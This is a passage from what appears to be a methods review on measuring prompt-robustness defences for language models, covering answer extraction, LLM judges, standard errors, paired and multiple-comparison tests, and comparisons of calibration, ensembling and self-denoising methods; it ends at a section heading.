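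Strict scoring does not seem to be the main cause of the loss on SQuAD. The loss in points is less than half as large under the most lenient scorer, but lenient scorers also give partial credit to wrong answers, which brings all the scores closer together near the top. Relative to the gap between the original score and 100, the loss is no smaller under lenient scorers than under exact match.

The MMLU result has a different weakness. Its scorer only has to check which option the model chose, but the rewriting changed the options too. In the paper's example, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option changed from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". The originals are names of theories, and a psychologist would not use the replacements. Kostić and colleagues instructed the rewriting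 model to preserve technical terms but report no human check that it did.

Some of the 7.7 points may therefore reflect harder questions rather than fragile models. This would also fit their findings that the models kept almost the same order on MMLU after the rewriting and that the larger ones lost more points, as one would expect if they had known more of the original terms.

Format failures may also have hidden losses in this study. The smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, scored 13.3% on MMLU, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its outputs probably contained no valid choice. Its score rose by 0.3 points when words changed, which made it the most robust of the 23 models by the drop alone.

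AMEGA is a set of 135 clinical questions, and a language model marked the answers against doctors' criteria. Replacing words lowered scores by an average of 1.25 points out of 50, and the drop was significant for nine models. Because AMEGA has so few questions, small drops are harder to detect than on MMLU.

### Separating format failures from wrong answers

An evaluation should count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. *xFinder* (2024), a method for extracting final answers, uses a separate label for outputs without a valid answer. If researchers report the share of such outputs for the defence and the zero-shot prompt, on both clean and perturbed questions, readers can see whether the defence mainly reduced unreadable answers.

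This count misses cases where the scorer extracts the wrong answer from an output, like the 12 in the apple problem. Researchers can catch these by saving all outputs and scoring them again with a more flexible method, without running the tested model again. *Promptception* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, searches for an answer letter first and calls GPT-4o mini only if the search fails. This saves money but leaves any wrongly extracted letters in place, so a random sample of the successful extractions needs checking too.

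For probability ranking, Guo and colleagues recommend checking the combined probability of the options and the most probable next token, and letting the model continue writing to see what it would answer. They also check that the options start with different tokens, because a scorer that uses only the first token cannot otherwise distinguish them. These checks need to cover both prompts, since a defence can change what the model writes first.

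A judge handles unusual phrasing better but makes its own mistakes. Hua and colleagues compared their judge with the majority verdict of the three human markers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.98 on ARC-Challenge but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the people also agreed less with each other. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found that a judge was more lenient than people about answers naming someone's job, where an answer could list more or fewer jobs than the reference.

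The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions can also affect the results. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own answers on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation across templates was 2.0 points, compared with 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) scores the same answer with five similarly worded judge instructions and examines whether each score agrees with most of the others.

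Good overall agreement with people is not enough to show that a judge treats two prompts alike. Suppose that both prompts are right 70% of the time, but the defended prompt produces longer explanations that make the judge more generous:

| | Plain prompt | Defended prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Right answers that the judge accepts | 95% | 99% |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 2% | 10% |
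| Judge's verdicts that are correct | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 67.1% | 72.3% |

The judge is about 96% accurate for both prompts, yet it gives the defence a lead of 5.2 points that does not exist. An audit therefore has to estimate the two acceptance rates separately for each prompt. People should mark a random sample of outputs from both, without knowing which prompt produced them or what the judge decided. If *a* is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, *b* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and *m* the accuracy it reports, then

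true accuracy = (*m* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

For the defended prompt, this gives (0.723 − 0.10) / (0.99 − 0.10) = 0.70. The audit should include clean and perturbed questions, because the judge may make different mistakes on misspelled questions. The human check by Hua and colleagues covered all 12 templates, but they report the judge's agreement only per benchmark, so a bias towards particular templates could remain hidden.

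## Chance differences on small benchmarks

Even with a perfect scorer, a defended prompt can beat a plain one by luck. A benchmark contains only some of the questions that could test a skill, and a different selection would give each prompt a somewhat different score. The *standard error* estimates the typical size of this variation. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions, it is

√[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

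In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends printing the standard error and the number of questions beside every benchmark score. Mu and colleagues report no standard errors, significance tests or repeated runs for RoP, but their scores are enough for a rough calculation.

RoP scored 63.0% on misspelled AQUA questions (160 of 254 correct), and the plain prompt scored 57.9% (147 of 254). Each score has a standard error of about 3 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference would be √(3.10² + 3.03²), or about 4.3 points. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the 5.1-point gain, would then run from −3.4 to 13.6 points. On this calculation, the gain could be due to chance, but the true gain could also be much larger.

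Differences of this size can appear without any plausible cause. With the plain prompt, o1-mini got 212 of the clean AQUA questions right and 223 of the versions with look-alike characters, even though those characters are very unlikely to have made the questions easier.

### Gains and losses behind a net gain of 13

The calculation above ignores the fact that both prompts were tested on the same questions. Some questions are hard under any prompt, so comparing the prompts question by question cancels out part of the luck in which questions were selected.

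McNemar's test compares two prompts on the same questions when each answer is either right or wrong. It leaves out the questions that both prompts got right or both got wrong, and counts how many each prompt alone got right. If the prompts are equally good, each of these remaining questions is like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that fair tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

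RoP's net gain of 13 could have arisen in many ways. Here are two invented possibilities:

| | Few changed answers | Many changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong with the plain prompt, right with RoP | 25 | 40 |
| Right with the plain prompt, wrong with RoP | 12 | 27 |
| Net gain | 13 | 13 |
| Paired standard error | 2.4 points | 3.2 points |
| p-value, exact test | 0.047 | 0.14 |

The first split is borderline at the 5% level, and the second is not significant. One more gain and one more loss in the first split would raise its p-value to 0.053. The published accuracies are consistent with both splits, and also with extremes such as 13 gains and no losses (p = 0.0002) or 107 gains and 94 losses (p of about 0.4).

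Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the paired standard error of a difference was usually close to the standard error of one model's score. By this rule of thumb, the standard error here would be 3.1 points, which corresponds to about 63 changed answers and a p-value of roughly 0.1. RoP's result would then be closer to the second split. But the rule comes from pairs of different models, and one model's answers under two prompts may differ less than two models' answers under the same prompt.

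Readers would not have to guess if Mu and colleagues had published the two counts. Miller suggests reporting the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two sets of question scores. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that calculates paired tests from a table with one row per answer. The library uses the exact version of McNemar's test when the two methods' results differ on fewer than 25 questions, and an approximation otherwise.

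### Stronger evidence in the same experiment

Other results for RoP are much harder to attribute to chance. These standard errors are again the unpaired ones, which are usually too large for prompts that answered the same questions:

| Dataset and perturbation | Questions | Plain | RoP | Gain in points | Standard error | Gain ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA, character errors | 254 | 57.9% | 63.0% | 5.1 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
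| AddSub, character errors | 395 | 86.8% | 87.3% | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| GSM8K, character errors | 1,319 | 69.1% | 72.9% | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| SingleEq, character errors | 508 | 89.2% | 95.3% | 6.1 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| AQUA, look-alike characters | 254 | 52.4% | 70.1% | 17.7 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| SVAMP, irrelevant statements | 1,000 | 54.2% | 76.7% | 22.5 | 2.1 | 10.9 |

The gain on GSM8K is smaller than the gain on AQUA, but it is stronger evidence because GSM8K has five times as many questions. A small benchmark can still give clear evidence if the effect is large, as with look-alike characters on AQUA.

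Several weak results can together provide strong evidence. Wang describes a method that divides each dataset's gain by its standard error, adds the results and divides the sum by the square root of the number of datasets. For the four rows with character errors, this gives (1.2 + 0.2 + 2.1 + 3.7) / 2 = 3.6, which corresponds to a p-value below 0.001. RoP's overall lead on misspelled questions is therefore very unlikely to come from a lucky selection of questions, even though the AQUA result alone is not enough to show this.

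### What a standard error over questions leaves out

The selection of questions is only one source of variation in a comparison.

| Source | What could have been different | Does the standard error over questions include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Another 254 AQUA problems | Yes |
| Random decoding | A second run gives a different answer to the same question | Yes, if the model answers each question independently |
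| Perturbations | "times" becomes "tiems" instead of "tmies" | Only the part that varies independently between questions |
| Wording | Another instruction or template | No, if all questions share one wording |

A standard error computed over questions does not capture variation in anything all the questions share. GPT-4o wrote one correction instruction for each perturbation in RoP, and a second attempt might have produced a better or worse one. Testing the same instruction on more questions would not show how much this matters. Researchers would have to repeat the whole procedure, including writing the instructions.

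Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divides the variation into components. In a simplified version with *N* questions and *V* wordings, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

variance = σ²(questions) / *N* + σ²(wordings) / *V* + σ²(interaction) / (*N* × *V*)

The interaction component covers wordings that help with some questions and hurt with others. Adding questions reduces the first and third terms but not the second.

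Suppose that accuracy is 70%, that it varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that there is no interaction. The standard errors in points are then:

| Questions | Counting questions only | Also counting wording, one wording used | Also counting wording, average over five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

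With 10,000 questions and one prompt wording, a 95% interval that leaves out variation between wordings extends 0.9 points either side of the score. It contains the average score over all wordings about a third of the time. Adding questions makes such an interval more misleading, because it narrows around the score for one arbitrary wording.

Messing found this effect with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Messing replaced the voters with a language model and tried to estimate the average result over three judge models and five judge instructions. Intervals based on one judge and one instruction worked reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average only 78% of the time. In two other applications, on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected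 ones.

Those percentages do not apply to every benchmark. In the safety application, differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance, and prompt wording made up less than 0.5%. On MMLU, which needs no judge, four wordings scored between 83.9% and 85.3%, and the terms involving wording made up 2.7% of the variance. The 2.7% is for 200 questions and an average over four wordings, so it would be higher with more questions or a single wording.

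Messing excluded a fifth wording, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, because many of its outputs ended too early. Marking those outputs wrong would have raised the share for wording to 70%.

Some evaluators make the opposite mistake and count only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions. This captures the randomness in decoding but ignores how scores would vary with different questions. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, has intervals of this kind, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also counted the variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

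Setting the temperature to zero makes the answers repeatable, but it does not make the score more precise. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test where the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. With one sampled answer per question, the scores have a variance of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, which is right for half the questions, so the variance is still 1/4. Averaging many sampled answers to each question would reduce it to 1/12.

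### How many questions a comparison needs

The required number of questions depends on the size of the gain and on how many answers change. Let *d* be the share of questions that only one of the two prompts gets right, and δ the true gain. Miller's formula for a paired comparison then becomes

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − δ²) / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, so the test would detect a true gain of this size 80% of the time. If 15% of answers change and the true gain is 3 points, *n* = 7.85 × (0.15 − 0.0009) / 0.0009, or about 1,300 questions.

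| True gain | 10% of answers change | 15% change | 25% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,950 | 2,940 | 4,900 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,300 | 2,170 |
| 5 points | 310 | 460 | 780 |

In Miller's own example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. The example assumes that each question's score is a probability between 0 and 1 rather than right or wrong, so there is less noise. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

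These numbers are for showing that a defence scores higher on perturbed questions. Showing that it reduces the loss from perturbation takes more questions, because the reduction is the defence's lead on perturbed questions minus its lead on clean ones, and both leads are noisy. If 15% of the clean answers change too, independently of the perturbed ones, detecting a 3-point reduction takes about 2,600 questions, each in a clean and a perturbed version. A significant lead on perturbed questions without a significant lead on clean ones is not enough to show a reduction, because the two leads may hardly differ.

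Many robustness tests are too small to reliably detect gains of a few points. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) introduced AdvGLUE, a widely used benchmark of adversarial changes to five language tasks. Its test set sizes below come from *Robust Fine-tuning via Perturbation and Interpolation from In-batch Instances* (2022). The last column shows the smallest true gain that a paired test would detect 80% of the time if 15% of the answers change.

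| Test set | Questions | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|
| AQUA | 254 | 6.7 points |
| AdvGLUE, RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 304 | 6.1 points |
| AdvGLUE, QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 422 | 5.2 points |
| AdvGLUE, QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 968 | 3.5 points |
| SVAMP | 1,000 | 3.4 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 3.0 points |
| AdvGLUE, SST-2 (is a review positive?) | 1,420 | 2.9 points |
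| AdvGLUE, MNLI (does one text follow from another?) | 1,864 | 2.5 points |

Some test sets are far smaller. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) tested translation on 30 items from AdvGLUE. In a right-or-wrong test of that size, 15% of the answers would be four or five. Even if a defence corrected five answers and spoiled none, the p-value would be 0.06, so the improvement would not be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

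When new questions are expensive, researchers can have the model answer each existing question several times and average the scores. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Wang found that random variation between answers to the same question usually added more noise to paired comparisons than the selection of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 8 points for a significant paired result, but by only 2 to 4 points after averaging.

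When a defence combines several model calls, each repetition has to run the whole procedure. Averaging the scores of five single answers measures the accuracy of one call, while taking a vote over those answers produces one result from a different method.

### Several damaged copies of one question

Another way to enlarge a test is to perturb each question several times, but the results on these copies are not independent. If the model can't do the underlying mathematics, it will probably get all five misspelled copies of a question wrong, and if a defence helps with one copy, it will probably help with the others.

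Suppose a test has 50 questions in five copies each. A defence corrects the answers to all five copies of eight questions and spoils the answers to all five copies of three others. If we count all 250 copies as separate items, the defence has 40 gains and 15 losses, with a p-value of about 0.001. If we count by question, it has 8 gains and 3 losses, with a p-value of 0.23. The second p-value is the right one here because the extra copies only repeated the same results.

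Real copies are rarely so uniform. *Clustered standard errors* handle the cases in between, by treating all copies of a question as one cluster. For each copy, the defended prompt's score minus the plain prompt's score is 1, 0 or −1. Subtract the average difference from each of these and add up the results within each cluster to get its sum *S*. With *n* copies in total and *C* clusters,

clustered standard error = (1/*n*) × √(*S*₁² + … + *S*_C²)

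If the copies of a question tend to change together, their deviations add up and make the squares large. If they vary independently, the deviations partly cancel, and the clustered formula gives about the same result as the ordinary one. In the example, the gain is 10 points, with a standard error of 2.9 points from the ordinary paired formula and 6.5 points from the clustered one.

Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for real models. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, which is much like having ten perturbed copies of each problem. The clustered standard error for a single model's score was 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 for the ordinary one, so the 2,500 items were about as informative as 700 independent questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

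Resampling whole questions achieves the same without a formula:

1. A program draws 50 questions at random from the original 50, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. It takes all five copies of each drawn question, with the answers from both prompts, and calculates the defence's gain.
3. It repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the gains form the confidence interval.

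The library that Chandrahas describes has a function for this. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses the same approach for tests with 30 questions in six paraphrases each. Kaplan also compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. The measured difference should be close to zero, so this is a useful check on the whole procedure. A researcher could likewise run the plain prompt twice and compare the two sets of results before comparing the prompt with a defence.

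Extra copies of a question still help somewhat, because they average out the chance effect of a particular typo. But once the average for each question is fairly precise, only new questions reduce the standard error much further.

### The best of many prompts

Chance differences become systematic when researchers try many prompts on the test questions and report the best one. The winner probably has a good prompt and good luck, and the luck will not carry over to new questions. If *K* prompts are equally good, the expected excess of the best score over the average is

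expected excess = *m*(*K*) × *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the noise that differs between prompts, and *m*(*K*) is the average maximum of *K* random draws from a standard normal distribution. *m*(*K*) is about 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for 20.

For 254 questions and an accuracy of 60%, Wang's rule of thumb gives a standard error of 3.1 points for the difference between two prompts, so *s* is 3.1/√2, or 2.2 points. The best of five equally good prompts would appear 2.5 points better than the average, and the best of 20 about 4.1 points better. If researchers tried 20 versions of a defence and only one baseline prompt, they should expect the best version to lead by about 4 points even if the defence did nothing. Ten equally good formats would also typically show a spread of nearly 7 points on so few questions.

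Messing applies this formula to leaderboards. Before launching Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, and only the best result became public. In Messing's Arena data, choosing the best of 27 equally good variants would raise the rating by 45 points on average with human votes. If a single judge model with a single instruction replaced the voters, the rise would be 56 points. Averaging over three judges and five instructions would reduce it to 32. Averaging over wordings thus gives a more representative result and reduces the gain from picking the luckiest variant.

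Researchers can keep the comparison fair by choosing both the defence prompt and the baseline prompt on one set of questions, then testing each once on another. The comparison is biased towards the defence if they tune only the defence on the test questions, and towards the baseline if they report the best of many baselines.

### Many comparisons in one table

A table with many results creates a similar problem even if each prompt is fixed in advance. Mu and colleagues compare RoP with the plain prompt on six datasets under five perturbations, which makes 30 comparisons. If there were no real differences, an average of about 1.5 comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level. If the tests were also independent, the probability of at least one significant result would be 79%.

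Holm's procedure corrects for this. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, here 0.05/30 = 0.0017. It compares the next with 0.05/29, and so on, until a p-value exceeds its threshold. That result and all later ones count as not significant. The borderline split for AQUA, with its p-value of 0.047, would not be significant unless nearly all the other comparisons had much smaller p-values.

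Chandrahas applied Holm's correction to the published MMLU scores of nine models, which allow 36 pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after the correction, including the 0.8-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three would have been significant without it, with p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03. Even a benchmark with 14,042 questions, like MMLU, can therefore leave some comparisons unresolved. But Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because only the overall scores were public, and a paired test might have found more of the gaps significant.

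The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the researchers made, including those they left out of the paper. It also makes real effects harder to detect. When the main claim is that a defence works overall, one combined test, chosen before seeing the results, is usually better than 30 separate ones.

### Very small tests and perfect scores

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions to see when this approximation fails. With 100 questions, intervals that should contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The intervals were less reliable with fewer questions, and clustered standard errors did not solve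 the problem.

The formula √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] fails most obviously when every answer is right. It then gives a standard error of zero, as if 20 correct answers proved that the model never makes a mistake. When scores are close to 100%, the upper end of the confidence interval can also exceed 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for a single accuracy measured on independent questions. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, is also valid but tends to be too wide. For clustered questions they prefer Bayesian methods, which can model the differences between clusters directly.

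For a test without any failures, the upper bound is easy to derive. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
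|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A developer who finds that a repair step spoils none of 100 clean answers can rule out a spoilage rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%, which would mean 20,000 spoiled answers in a million. The same reasoning applies when a defence blocks every input in a small hostile set. In both cases the trials must be independent and resemble real use. Ten variants of each of ten attacks do not count as 100 independent trials, and the bound does not cover an attacker who keeps searching until something works.

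## What comparisons under one protocol have found

Results from separate papers are hard to rank because each paper uses its own models, questions and scoring. Some researchers have therefore tested several methods under the same conditions, but their baselines still differ. Only two of the five comparisons below use a plain zero-shot prompt as the main baseline. In the most recent comparison, *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) mainly tested ways of training a model to be less sensitive to its prompt.

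| Comparison | Main baseline | What varies | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seleznyov and colleagues | Two solved examples | Layout of the prompt | Spread over ten formats |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Plain zero-shot prompt | Words or characters in the instruction | Performance drop rate |
| Cao and colleagues | Plain zero-shot prompt | Wording of the user's request | Worst score over eleven wordings |
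| Zheng and Saparov | Zero-shot chain of thought | Words and sentences in the question | Accuracy on perturbed questions |
| Sadrieh and Štefánik | Training with one template per dataset | Wording and structure of the prompt | Average, best and worst score over templates |

### Calibration and ensembles across prompt formats

Seleznyov and colleagues tested eight small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with 1,000 questions per task. Their baseline prompt contained two solved examples in the question's format, so it was probably steadier than a zero-shot prompt. They didn't test a zero-shot prompt, so we don't know how far each method would beat one.

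For each model and task, they measured the spread across ten formats with the baseline and with the competing method, and took the difference. They then used a t-test to check whether the average difference over the 52 tasks was zero. They counted a method as winning on a model if its spread was significantly lower than the baseline's.

| Method | Models with significantly lower spread | Accuracy compared with the baseline |
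|---|---|---|
| Batch Calibration | 6 of 8 | Higher on all eight models |
| Template ensemble (averaged probabilities) | 4 of 8 | Lower |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | 1 of 8 | Much higher |

Chance probably doesn't explain the results of the first two methods, since eight tests of a method with no effect would produce only 0.4 significant results on average. Fine-tuning tied with the baseline on six models, had a significantly lower spread on one, and had a significantly higher spread on another. These results are weak evidence that fine-tuning affects spread.

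Fine-tuning improved accuracy because the models trained on up to 1,000 labelled questions from each of the same 52 tasks, whereas the prompting methods had only two solved examples. When Seleznyov and colleagues instead trained the models on about 50,000 examples from a different dataset, accuracy fell below the two-shot baseline.

Batch Calibration is the clear winner here, because it made accuracy both higher and steadier at almost no extra cost.

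### When one answer is much more common

In real products, one answer is often far more common than the others. For example, nearly all the messages that a harassment detector checks may be harmless. The tasks in the main experiment were not like this, so Seleznyov and colleagues removed questions until the most common answer was correct for 90% of the questions in each task, with the other answers sharing the remaining 10% equally.

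Accuracy is a poor measure for such a test, because a program that always gives the common answer scores 90%. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient instead, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for predictions unrelated to the correct answers. This table shows each method's average rank on that measure over models and tasks, where 1 is best:

| Method | Original tasks | One answer makes up 90% |
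|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Batch Calibration | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Two-shot baseline | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Template ensemble | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Batch Calibration now ranks behind the baseline, because it cannot distinguish a common answer from one that the prompt unfairly favours. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for every film review. If half the reviews in a batch are positive, the two labels have the same average log-probability, and subtracting these averages changes nothing. If 90% are positive, the average for "negative" is much lower, so subtracting the averages raises the score for "negative" much more than the score for "positive". A review then needs a probability of about 0.85 of being positive to count as positive, so the method would relabel a positive review with a probability of 0.8 as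 negative.

The coefficient fell for every method, but part of the drop comes from how unevenly the labels are distributed. A program that is right 80% of the time on each of two labels scores 0.60 if the labels are equally common and 0.41 if one makes up 90% of the questions. The methods' ranks are more informative because all the methods were tested on the same questions.

When using calibration, Seleznyov and colleagues recommend adjusting for the expected share of each answer. A developer who knows that 90% of messages are harmless could calibrate towards that share instead of an equal split. Unlike a plain prompt, this requires an estimate of the shares, and the estimate may become outdated.

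### Majority voting with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3

For two larger models, Seleznyov and colleagues used ten of the 52 tasks and replaced the averaging of probabilities with a majority vote over five formats. These are the averages over the ten tasks:

| | GPT-4.1, two-shot | GPT-4.1, vote | DeepSeek V3, two-shot | DeepSeek V3, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.4% | 62.5% | 74.1% | 74.2% |
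| Spread | 3.2 points | 1.8 points | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 point | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 0.9 points |

Both models were already far steadier than the small ones. On the same tasks, the two-shot baseline had a spread of 16.1 points with Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 with Qwen 2.5 7B. The two larger models still had spreads well above their averages on some tasks, reaching 8 to 10 points. Voting reduced the spread in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and by at least 44% in nine of them.

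The vote did not make the models more accurate, so its only benefit is steadier results. That benefit is hard to judge from the spread in accuracy, because simply averaging the accuracy of five independently chosen formats would reduce the standard deviation to 1/√5, or 45%, of the original without changing any answers. Voting reduced it to 50% of the original for GPT-4.1 and 60% for DeepSeek V3, which is no better than averaging the scores. Measuring answer consistency before and after the vote would be more informative.

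GPT-4.1 may also have had little sensitivity to format left to remove. If each task again had 1,000 questions, Wang's rule of thumb suggests that ten equally good formats would show a spread of about 3 points by chance. GPT-4.1's average spread of 3.2 points is therefore weak evidence that any format was better than the others. The baseline used one call per question and the vote used five, so a developer would pay five times as much for a fairly small improvement.

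### Repairing a damaged instruction

Agrawal and colleagues provide the most direct comparison with a plain zero-shot prompt. They tested Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large on three tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a text answers a question, and whether a film review is positive. Each task had six instructions, which an attack program damaged by replacing words or changing characters, leaving the answer labels intact.

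| Method | Drop rate, replaced words | Drop rate, character errors | Average improvement | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain zero-shot prompt | 17.4% | 7.7% | | 80.1% |
| Perplexity smoothing | 18.2% | 11.0% | −16.3% | 79.3% |
| Instruction ensembling | 13.0% | 3.7% | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Self-denoising | 13.0% | 1.6% | 41.7% | 80.0% |
| Iterative self-denoising | 12.5% | 1.5% | 44.3% | 80.0% |
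| Fine-tuned iterative self-denoising | 7.2% | 3.0% | 59.2% | 79.1% |

The 41.7% "average improvement" is the relative reduction in the drop rate, not a 41.7-point rise in accuracy. Averaged over the two kinds of damage, the plain prompt lost about 12.6% of its clean accuracy, or roughly 10 points, while self-denoising lost about 7.3%, or roughly 6 points. Self-denoising therefore got about four more questions right in every hundred when the instruction was damaged.

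Self-denoising changed clean accuracy by only 0.1 points, so almost all of this gain is added robustness. Perplexity smoothing did worse than the plain prompt on both clean and damaged instructions.

Self-denoising removed 79% of the loss from character errors but only 25% of the loss from replaced words, probably because a misspelled word contains more clues to the original than a wrong word does. The iterative form, which repeats the repair, lowered the drop rate by only another 0.5 points for replaced words and 0.1 for character errors. On the question-answering task, its drop rate was higher than a single repair's (9.1% against 8.5%). With only six instructions per task, these differences are too small to show which version is better.

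Instruction ensembling used about five times as many calls per question as self-denoising but did no better on replaced words and worse on character errors. More calls therefore cannot explain self-denoising's better results. The ensemble's individual repairs may have been worse because the model chose their words partly at random.

All of the gains may be exaggerated, because the attack program searched for the version of each instruction that reduced accuracy most. If it searched against the undefended model, as the formula for the drop rate suggests, it picked instructions that were unusually bad for that model, and almost any rewording might recover some of the lost accuracy. Rewording alone is not enough, since perplexity smoothing also reworded the instructions and made results worse. But a control that paraphrases the damaged instruction without trying to repair it would show how much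 of the gain depends on repairing it.

### What the fine-tuned repair model had seen

The best result in the table comes from a model that Agrawal and colleagues trained further to repair damaged text, so the defence involves more than prompting. They used 2,882 pairs of damaged and original texts. Of these, 2,530 were ordinary questions and sentences from AdvGLUE, and the other 352 were instructions from the library that accompanies PromptRobust.

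None of the training pairs came from the three test datasets, so the fine-tuned model had not seen the test questions or their instructions. But it was trained on instructions written in a similar style, since the test instructions came from the same library as the 352 training instructions. It was also trained on the same kinds of damage, since the training data included damage from TextFooler and DeepWordBug, the two attack programs in the test.

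Fine-tuning helped only with replaced words, where the drop rate fell from 12.5% to 7.2%. For character errors, the drop rate rose from 1.5% to 3.0%, and clean accuracy fell by about a point. The advantage might shrink with an attack program that was absent from the training data, so a fair test of the fine-tuned version would use such a program, and ideally instructions from another source.

### Rewriting requests that contain no errors

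An earlier comparison shows that asking a model to rewrite a prompt can also do serious harm. Cao and colleagues gave three Llama-2 models user requests in eleven fluent wordings, using their benchmark RobustAlpacaEval. In one condition the model first rewrote each request in the way it preferred. In another it combined its predictions for all eleven wordings into one response. The scores are win rates against GPT-4, in percent:

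| | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, original wording | 25.6 | 27.5 | 32.2 |
| Plain prompt, average wording | 19.5 | 24.0 | 29.2 |
| Plain prompt, worst wording | 5.4 | 4.8 | 9.4 |
| Rewritten by the model, average wording | 9.5 | 10.8 | 15.7 |
| Rewritten by the model, worst wording | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Combined predictions, any wording | 22.4 | 17.3 | 31.4 |

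Rewriting lowered the average score by 10 to 14 points and also lowered the worst score. It reduced the standard deviation between wordings for the two smaller models, from 13.3 to 8.7 points and from 16.3 to 10.5, but only because the scores were more uniformly low.

Combining the predictions raised the worst score for all three models. Compared with the average wording, it scored 2.8 points higher for the 7B model and 2.2 higher for the 70B model, but 6.7 lower for the 13B model. It scored lower than the original wording for all three. The original requests were, on average, better prompts than the paraphrases, so if real users write more like the originals, a plain prompt would have served them better on average and needed only one call.

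Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to respond to one wording as they had responded to another. The average score fell for all three models, by 0.2 to 2.7 points, and the worst score improved only for the 13B model. The researchers suggest that the models were learning from their own flawed responses.

These models are old, and the scores have no confidence intervals. The large losses from rewriting are still a useful warning because they appeared in all three models. A plausible cause is that a fluent request has no error to repair, and each change risks losing something the user wanted.

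The same experiments help explain why perplexity smoothing failed. Cao and colleagues calculated the correlation between a wording's perplexity and the quality of the response. For the Llama models, about 45% of the requests showed little or no correlation. The rest were split almost evenly between requests where lower perplexity went with better responses and requests where it went with worse ones. A method that selects the wording with the lowest perplexity will therefore often select a worse prompt.

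### Zero-shot reasoning and damaged examples

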